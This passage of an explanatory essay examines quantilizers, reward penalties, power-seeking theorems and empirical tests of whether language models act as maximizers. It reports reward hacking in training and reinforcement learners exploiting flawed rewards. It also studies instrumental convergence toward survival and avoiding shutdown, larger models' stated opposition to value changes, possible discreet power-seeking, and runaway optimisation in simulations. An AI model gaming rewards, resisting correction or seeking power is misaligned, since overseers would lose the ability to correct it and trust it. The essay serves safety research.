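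As with Ann's promise to pay Ben, this works only if the states record what matters. If the trading program's state counts recent orders, the reference policy almost never reaches the state "ten in a row", and a policy that reaches it often gets an enormous penalty.

Kosoy's version also shows that quantilizing is another kind of maximization. A quantilizer often takes an action with less expected utility than another available one, so it isn't a maximizer in any single choice. But its strategy maximizes the result it can guarantee against the worst possible hidden costs.

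### Finding a safe base distribution

*Embedded Agency*, a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, but a very accurate model of a person might predict nearly the same action every time, which leaves little to choose from. A uniform distribution over all possible actions is easy to write down, but there is no particular reason to think it is safe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists quantilizers that use a uniform distribution among the decision rules that tend to favour larger sets of options.

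A quantilizer can also be less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer because, as MIRI points out, it will seldom do so if the base distribution makes this action rare enough. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that when a quantilizer does build or improve a machine, it has no special reason to make the result a quantilizer too.

The same work warns that lowering the risk setting, q, is tempting because a smaller q seems to improve performance, and the danger may not show until the system suddenly fails. The theorem's guarantee is weak when q is very small. With q at one in a million, it allows a hidden cost up to a million times that of the base distribution.

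### When imitation gives a better guarantee

Carey asks when quantilizing beats copying the people who demonstrate a task. He divides an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the designers have written down, and an implicit reward, which they haven't. He assumes that the demonstrators' average loss from the implicit part is at most k, because a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake still shouldn't make it repeatedly.

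If hidden losses can be any size but there are no hidden gains, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its true value is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. If hidden losses have a limit, either imitation or ordinary maximization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose two actions are equally common in the demonstrations, and one has a hidden gain of a million while the other has a hidden loss of a million. The gain and loss cancel out for an imitator, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful action and drop the beneficial one.

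This limits the theorem more than its short proof suggests. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general, autonomous AI could do astronomical good or harm, so only imitation is safe in theory. Quantilization suits narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough and the person has written down or demonstrated everything important.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The first rewarded a car for being far to the right when its real task was to reach a finish line, the second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring of several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations. On all three tasks they had better true scores than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which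 exploited the flaw each time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat an imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. The theorem covered only the pinball task, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help.

### Penalizing distance from the base distribution

Developers of language models already use a softer limit. When they train a model on a reward that stands for human judgements, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which serves as the base distribution. The trained model's probabilities P are meant to maximize

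average reward − β × KL(P, D)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P(a)/D(a)) over the answers the trained model gives. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r(a)/β), where r(a) is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This penalty protects against small errors in the reward but not large ones. Suppose there are again 10,000 equally likely answers, β = 1, and the reward is 0 for every harmless answer but mistakenly positive for the disastrous one. The trained model gives the disastrous answer about 1.5% of the time if the mistaken reward is 5, and 69% of the time if it is 10. A 1% quantilizer gives that answer 1% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the answers. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that training with this penalty can fail when very large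 errors in the reward are common enough.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the two designs belong to one family. Rényi divergence measures the distance between two distributions and has an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 1, it is the KL penalty. As α goes to infinity, it depends only on the largest ratio P(a)/D(a), and an agent that trades reward against this penalty is a quantilizer. The penalty sets a firm cap on how much likelier any single action can become only in this limit.

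### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want agents that don't maximize a score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the user gives the agent an aspiration set, a range of acceptable totals on one or more measures. The agent finds ways of acting whose expected totals fall within the set and chooses among them using performance and safety criteria. A delivery robot, for instance, might aim to deliver 18 to 22 parcels a day while driving 30 to 40 kilometres. It never combines parcels and kilometres into a single number, because the user has built any trade-off between them into the set.

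To keep the agent from maximizing its chance of success, Heitzig's group sets a target for the expected total and lets the user ask for a probability of success well below 100%.

But a plan can have an acceptable average and still risk an extreme outcome. A plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a million paperclips, and otherwise none, produces 100 on average, which is within a range of 90 to 110. The safety criteria have to exclude such plans, so this design depends on good safety criteria much as a quantilizer depends on a good base distribution.

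### Tests on language models

Most recent tests use best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n, so the probability of returning it is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore obeys the same bound as a 1% quantilizer, and choosing a smaller n limits optimization in much the same way as choosing a larger q.

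Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n picks has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise and then fall. In one experiment they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50, a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest achieved about 10% higher average true quality than best-of-n.

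They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as true. Where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen limit kept it at its peak. In some cases the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and ignoring them worked best. Finding the right limit requires a sample of answers with true scores. Engineers can therefore find the turning point when a trusted judge can score the task, but this doesn't answer Maier and colleagues' worry about goals that nobody can measure.

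Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried a more selective limit. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the reward. They tested this "caution" on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), with up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512:

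| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-reward answer out of 512 eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Ignoring the reward and returning the most typical-looking answer worked best. This fits Carey's point that imitation can be better when the explicit reward is a poor guide. The network had been trained only on school mathematics problems, so caution also worked reasonably well on problems unlike its training data.

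Limits during training can help too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned in an environment that allowed cheating. Without intervention, it had a hack rate of 79.0% and scored 11.5 on LeetCode programming problems. Adjusting the "advantage", the training signal for how much better than expected an answer did, cut the hack rate to 18.1% and raised the score to 20.1. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the hack rate fell from 75.2% to 16.0% and the score rose from 14.0 to 24.5.

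These two methods correct the measure more than they limit the search. A system that uses caution still returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. The methods show that a system can perform better while exploiting a flawed reward less, but they do not test quantilizers.

### Do these limits cost too much?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind judge that satisficers and quantilizers would lose a lot of performance because these designs restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. They don't expect the designs to be worth that loss. They give no measurements, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't tested most such designs in frontier systems.

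The quantilizer's own guarantee provides a good argument for their view, because the cap applies to successes as well as disasters. Suppose an AI that imitates people solves a very hard puzzle once in a million attempts. A 1% quantilizer built on it solves the puzzle at most once in 10,000 attempts. For the quantilizer to solve it reliably, q would have to be about one in a million, which would make the guarantee nearly worthless. A quantilizer therefore can't reliably solve problems far beyond the base distribution without losing most of its guarantee, and these include many of the problems that people most want advanced AI to solve.

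The loss in performance from limiting optimization can be small when the base distribution already succeeds fairly often. If one attempt in 50 works and the proxy scores those attempts highest, a 1% quantilizer can succeed every time. The best-of-n tests are of this kind, and limiting the search improved their results because the unlimited search had gone past the point where performance peaked. A stronger base model also reduces the loss, since it needs less selection. But its ordinary behaviour is then no longer just what people would do, so someone has to show that it is safe.

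Yu and colleagues partly agree with DeepMind. They call an earlier method by Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move and so penalizes unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The earlier method's accuracy doesn't fall as n grows, but it seldom exceeds the accuracy of best-of-n with the ideal n. That is a demanding comparison, because engineers often don't know the ideal n.

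Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training could reward it for writing tests that are easy to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the agent's test-writing based on whether an overseer approved of the tests, regardless of whether the program later succeeded. This is the only method of this kind that Shah and colleagues say researchers have tested in frontier systems, although they expect it to reduce performance somewhat on tasks that need long-term planning.

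### The values these designs bring in

A base distribution of human behaviour favours whatever people already do, so a quantilizer that uses one limits unusual actions whether they are harmful or beneficial. Suppose that in 1840 one doctor in a million disinfected their hands between patients. A 1% quantilizer based on doctors' behaviour would have chosen disinfection at most once in 10,000 cases, even if its utility function correctly ranked disinfection first.

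A quantilizer also offers little protection against common wrongs. If an action's base probability is at least q, the cap allows it to take that action every time. Suppose 5% of letting agents' decisions involve quiet discrimination that raises rents. A 1% quantilizer that ranks decisions by rent could discriminate in every case. Choosing whose behaviour counts as ordinary is therefore partly a moral decision, and the people who suffer from ordinary behaviour may have good reason to object.

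Choosing q requires another judgement, about how bad the worst hidden outcome could be, which the designers have failed to write down. In the example with 10,000 actions, the 10% quantilizer did far better than the 1% quantilizer because the disaster reduced the result by 10,000. If it had reduced the result by only 100, the 1% quantilizer would have done better, with a net result of 98.5 against 94.9. The designers must also decide how much weight to give a worst case compared with an average. Buchak thinks expected utility theory is wrong to fix this kind of attitude to risk for everyone. The people who gain from a smaller q, such as the owners of the trading program, may not be the ones who lose their savings when the market crashes.

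## Does maximizing push agents toward power, whatever they value?

Researchers want to limit optimization partly because they expect agents with very different goals to seek the same means. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and unchanged goals would each raise an agent's chance of achieving any of a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Later writers group most of these means together as power.

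If the argument is sound, the maximizing frame fails the tendency test. Building maximizers would make a contest over resources more likely whichever goals the builders chose, even if a utility function can express any goal. Tarsney points out that the usual case for catastrophe needs two further premises: that developers can't be confident they have trained the tendency to seek power out of an agent before deploying it, and that a superhuman agent seeking power would be disastrous. The tendency test doesn't depend on either premise.

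### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a room where the agent can choose B, C or D. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we assign its utilities at random in a way that treats all four outcomes alike, and we ignore ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and three of the four are behind the second door. Three-quarters of maximizers therefore take the second door, although none of them needs to value choice for its own sake.

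To see how much of this is due to maximizing, suppose the four utilities are 10, 7, 4 and 1, assigned to the outcomes at random. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 5 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 7. Each of these is behind the first door a quarter of the time, so the satisficer takes the first door with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼ = ¼ and the second with probability ¾. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.5 behaves in the same way. An agent that seeks the worst outcome also takes the second door ¾ of the time on average.

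The reason is symmetry. Suppose a rule for choosing responds only to the utilities of the outcomes, so that two outcomes that swap utilities also swap their chances of being chosen. If every way of dealing out the utilities is equally likely, no outcome can have a higher average chance than another. The four chances add up to 1, so each must be ¼. The tendency comes from choosing by outcomes, and maximizing is only one way of doing that. (An agent that chooses between doors can be less drawn to the second. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 4, and picks at random between doors that lead to something acceptable, takes the second door five-eighths of the time.)

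The two rules give different results when going through the second door carries a utility penalty. If the penalty is 2.5 units, three-quarters of maximizers still go through, because a maximizer will give up an outcome worth 7 for one worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The satisficer with a threshold of 5 goes through only five-eighths of the time. If the penalty rises to 3.5, the maximizers' share falls to a half, while the satisficer's stays at five-eighths. A maximizer accepts the penalty whenever it still gains overall, whereas this satisficer may accept it whenever the result still meets its threshold, so which of them is more likely to go through depends on the size of the penalty.

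### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results for reinforcement learning. They assume that the environment is fully observable and has finitely many states, that each state has a reward, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. They define a state's power as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle either there or in one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

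Their theorems define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and counting all the versions of it that result from swapping rewards between states. If the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, and the agent can reach those futures in no other way, then at least as many of these versions favour the first action as favour the second. When agents maximize their average reward over the long run, most reward functions in this sense also favour avoiding any given terminal state, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

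The theorems don't imply that the more powerful option is always the likelier choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the step toward greater power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utilities, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and a piece of fruit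 does in the other four. In general, if each setting that leads to death has n rearrangements of its own that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

Many rules other than maximizing meet this condition, including one that picks a final state at random. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses death doesn't, because changing its settings has no effect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people want to direct one method at many tasks. If so, the frame's best claim to neutrality, that it accepts any goal and treats all outcomes alike until it has one, also produces the tendency to favour whichever side offers more outcomes.

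### Options that power cannot rank

These theorems apply to agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Tarsney drops that assumption and considers maximizers that face any finite tree of choices and chance events, with any utility function over the final outcomes. He assumes that the process generating their utilities favours no outcome, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

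An agent has more power, in his sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does and some more, a random maximizer is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the maximizer is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed. Gathering free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

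But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which of the two a random maximizer is likelier to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out a single outcome and get one of the other three at random. In another, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can achieve:

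| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (utility 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome (utility 1, the rest 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants help reaching the best one. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't tell which kind it is.

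Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a real chance of near-absolute power than of systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be close to its best possible position, whatever its utilities.

One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. They compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

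### Russian roulette

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires but finds less convergence than Bostrom does. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more acts and normally distributed desires, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In choices with several stages, it is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later, as in the two-door example, and in many simple cases to keep its current desires. Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list too, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

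Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger. A bias toward having more choices can therefore lead an agent to risk its life.

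This is consistent with Tarsney's theorems, because neither option leaves open everything that the other does, so his measures of power don't rank them. But it shows how easily a choice that matters for survival can fall outside those theorems. Gallow also warns that one can define power in a way that makes it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power.

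### Having power and pursuing it

Bostrom moves from the claim that power would help many agents to the claim that many will pursue it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to become one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks a theorem about avoiding shutdown mostly bears on whether people could stop an agent already doing this, not on whether it would start.

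In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Seeking extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no other options. Seeking extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many situations, but for many goals the extra resources make no difference. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

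Maximizing itself makes a difference here. A maximizer that cared only about getting the gum would take a free million dollars if the money raised its chance from 99.9% to 99.99%, while a satisficer content with 99.9% would have no reason to. Sharadin's comments on open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, suggest the reply that even an agent that could use extreme resources may do better by not seeking them, because acquiring them is harder than acquiring moderate ones and can go wrong in worse ways.

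The dispute then depends on how large the drawbacks of acquiring more power would be for an agent. Gallow argues that anyone who claims to know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires can't assume these drawbacks would be small, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad makes a clever objection to the use of counting in these theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

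If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. The two-door example has the same weakness. If we divide outcome A into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, and give each its own random utility, 10/13 ≈ 77% of maximizers now take the first door.

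A defender could answer that few agents care about wallpaper, while many care about things that an active agent can affect and a dormant one can't. That seems right, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the argument was supposed to work without such claims. As with Maurice's holidays, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Tarsney's first two measures don't require counting outcomes, because they compare choices by whether one leaves open everything that another does. But they still depend on how outcomes are described, because survival includes everything that destruction offers only if "switched off" and "awake but doing nothing" are treated as the same outcome.

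### Random goals and trained goals

Nobody trains an AI system by choosing its goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI systems as anything close to random.

Thorstad uses his own values as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we list many other crimes he could commit against her and shuffle the values he places on all these outcomes, most of the shuffles will favour a crime. That doesn't show he could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Thorstad thinks a system that learned about values from reasonable training data might likewise come to prefer shutdown to harming people,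 and that this wouldn't be luck. He reports that GPT-4o, which he chose as an example of a model that was far from leading, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do.

Training can also make power-seeking more likely than chance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that gaining power often leads to useful results, which developers reward. If developers punish power-seeking when they see it, a system might learn to seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching. The same paper cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximize the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. The experiment is better evidence about trained systems than a theorem about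 permutations, but it covers only one kind of training in a game.

The theorems are most useful as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Anyone who knows how developers trained the agent should give that knowledge more weight than the theorems, whether it makes power-seeking seem more or less likely.

### Removing the tendency

An agent that cares about how it acts, as well as what results, may not favour the second door. If it also has a random utility for each door, and these are large enough to outweigh the utilities of the outcomes, it takes the second door half the time. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about such an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so some tendency toward power may remain. But developers could instil the dislike deliberately. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing control would still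 be a maximizer if the description of each outcome included how the agent brought it about. Thornley's agents, which have preferential gaps between runs of different lengths, avoid one form of the tendency without needing such an aversion.

A short time horizon can also remove the push toward power. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent cares only about the next state, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to enter a room with many exits and a room with few, because the exits only affect what it can do later.

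A quantilizer favours the second door only as much as its base distribution does. Suppose people in the same position choose A 90% of the time and divide the remaining 10% equally between B, C and D. With random utilities and q = 0.5, a quantilizer based on their behaviour takes the second door 10% of the time on average, compared with 75% for a uniform base distribution, and at most 20% of the time for any particular set of utilities. If the base distribution came from people who take whatever power they can, the quantilizer would do the same.

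## Do present AI systems behave like maximizers?

The theorems about power matter less if the systems people build are not maximizers. Asking whether language models (programs that generate text and now run many AI agents) are maximizers can mean asking whether training maximizes a score, whether the trained model's choices fit a utility function, or whether the model pushes outcomes as far as it can. These questions can have different answers. For example, an agent whose utility stops rising at fifty units of money fits a utility function perfectly but has no reason to seek a fifty-first unit.

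### What training maximizes

Training maximizes a score, at least roughly. Developers adjust a model in small steps, first to predict text and then to increase its reward, but nobody expects the process to reach the highest possible score.

A language model trained to maximize a reward score need not pursue that score itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking the reward models used in training for a language model's own values. They looked for those values in the model's choices instead.

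### Fitting a utility function to paired choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. This gave them the probability that a model picks one state over another.

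They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose the first 76% of the time. If the averages are 2 and 0, it should do so 92% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking, plus noise, accounts for most of the choices.

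The fit improved with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. This result is more telling because two methods of measuring the gaps between utilities could easily have disagreed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the gaps from choices among lotteries, whereas here they come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another.

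In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This suggests the utilities have some influence outside the paired format, but a maximizer would name that option every time.

The models' preferences only partly match what theories of instrumental convergence predict. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which fits Bostrom's expectation that agents protect their goals. But they were also more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their moderate preference for non-coercive power didn't grow with scale. These are stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues note that they do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

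The forced-choice format also makes preferences look complete. When a model has no clear preference, it often gives the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over both orders to get 50%, which makes the fitted utilities predict other choices better. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way, since it can't decline the question. Slightly improving one outcome could distinguish a gap from indifference, because a model with a gap might still give the same letter in both orders.

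### How stable are the preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that measure which culture's values a model shares: that the results don't depend on the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model take a given culture's perspective. They concluded that such surveys are unreliable without systematic checks. The two results are compatible, because an average over many versions of a question can be stable even if the answers vary between versions.

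A more direct challenge comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which reports significant intransitivity for every combination of model and dataset tested. In one example, a model choosing whom to sacrifice picks a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favours sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings can produce a circle like this. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

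- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although each ranking is transitive.

The statistical test behind the general claim is less decisive than the example. It checks whether an AI model that usually picks A over B and B over C picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The paper states that every model of noise around a single ranking obeys this rule, but the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can break it. Suppose A and B have average utilities of 2 and 1 with almost no noise, and C has an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 4. Their model then predicts A over B almost always, B over C 60% of the time and A over C only 69% of the time. Violations of the rule therefore don't refute their model, but the circle of sacrifices does, because their model always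 predicts that the outcome with the higher average will be picked more often.

Even so, a statistically significant departure from a single ranking may be small. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with questions about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices, and no model scored below 88.9% in any domain. A single ranking is a good approximation for these models on these questions, though not an exact description.

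Predicting choices among a fixed set of outcomes is also a fairly weak test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that vary by degree. If a ladder ran from a slight injury to a severe one, a coherent model should like each step less than the one before. The researchers compared every step with 30 other statements and found less coherence than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more for coherence than its size.

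That is evidence that the models' values don't extend sensibly to new cases, but not that they violate the axioms. A utility function can rank a moderate injury below both a slight one and a severe one. Calling this ranking incoherent requires an assumption about how a reasonable agent would care about severity, which the axioms don't include.

Numerical answers are less consistent than choices. Some AI agents ask a language model how much a person would pay for something, estimate the person's utility function from the answers, and act on the estimate. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results don't show what the models themselves prefer. But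 an agent that maximized such an estimate could still serve its user badly.

### Where the coherence might come from

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* questions whether it is surprising that models behave according to utility theory when developers train them by methods that assume the axioms of rational choice. A typical reward model gives every answer a score, on the assumption that people tend to choose the answer with the higher score. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can easily reshape preferences. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 paired choices from a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

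The objection is reasonable, and the main results of *Utility Engineering* can't rule it out, since most of the experiments used chat models that developers had already tuned. Testing the same models before tuning would help. But ordinary reward training scores answers to users, not states of the world, so it doesn't directly teach a model to rank a kayak against a carbon tax. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text explains why larger models' utilities resemble each other. A model trained on enough human writing could learn, without any reward, that an asteroid impact is worse than a government shutdown.

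On either explanation, the coherence comes from how people made these systems, so it gives little support to the broader claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to satisfy the axioms.

### Preferences that don't affect the work

Other things being equal, a maximizer will do more to bring about an outcome it prefers than one it ranks lower. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do this. They asked their seven models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Sometimes the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

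Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. The models could have done better work, because simply telling them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They did not ignore consequences entirely, since entries written for a sponsor that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

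A defender of the utility model could reply that the AI models didn't believe in the sponsor. Harmful causes did change the models' behaviour, which weakens this reply but doesn't refute it, since developers may have trained the models to balk at harmful requests whether or not they seem real. A maximizer might also care far more about following instructions than about anything the sponsor could fund. But then the utilities fitted to its paired choices would leave out the main driver of its behaviour. An AI agent's answers to hypothetical choices are not enough to predict what it will do.

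### Keeping a quantity within limits

A model can rank outcomes consistently without always ranking more of something above less. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) directly tested whether language models respect limits, using four simple simulations and two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step, the model saw the state of the simulation, its reward for each objective, and the full history of the run, and answered with one or two whole numbers.

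| Task | What it required | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a target | Keep it near the target | Mostly succeeded |
| Two quantities with targets | Keep both near their targets | Tended to push one far above its target |
| Two totals with diminishing rewards | Divide the harvest between them | Tended to put everything into one |
| A renewable resource | Harvest at a steady, moderate rate | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

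The failures often began after dozens of successful steps. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that models usually didn't recover. Some runs succeeded to the end, but the researchers published no failure rates. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, because each failure starts at a different step and may affect either quantity. That is a good reason to examine individual runs, but without rates the experiment is evidence only that such failures happen, not of how often they do.

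In the most dramatic run, GPT-4o mini had to keep two quantities near 100. The model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but lost ten points for every unit of excess when a quantity was more than 10 above its target. From step 31 it mostly raised its consumption of one resource by five units at a time (15, 20, 25 and so on). By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above the target. On that step the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000.

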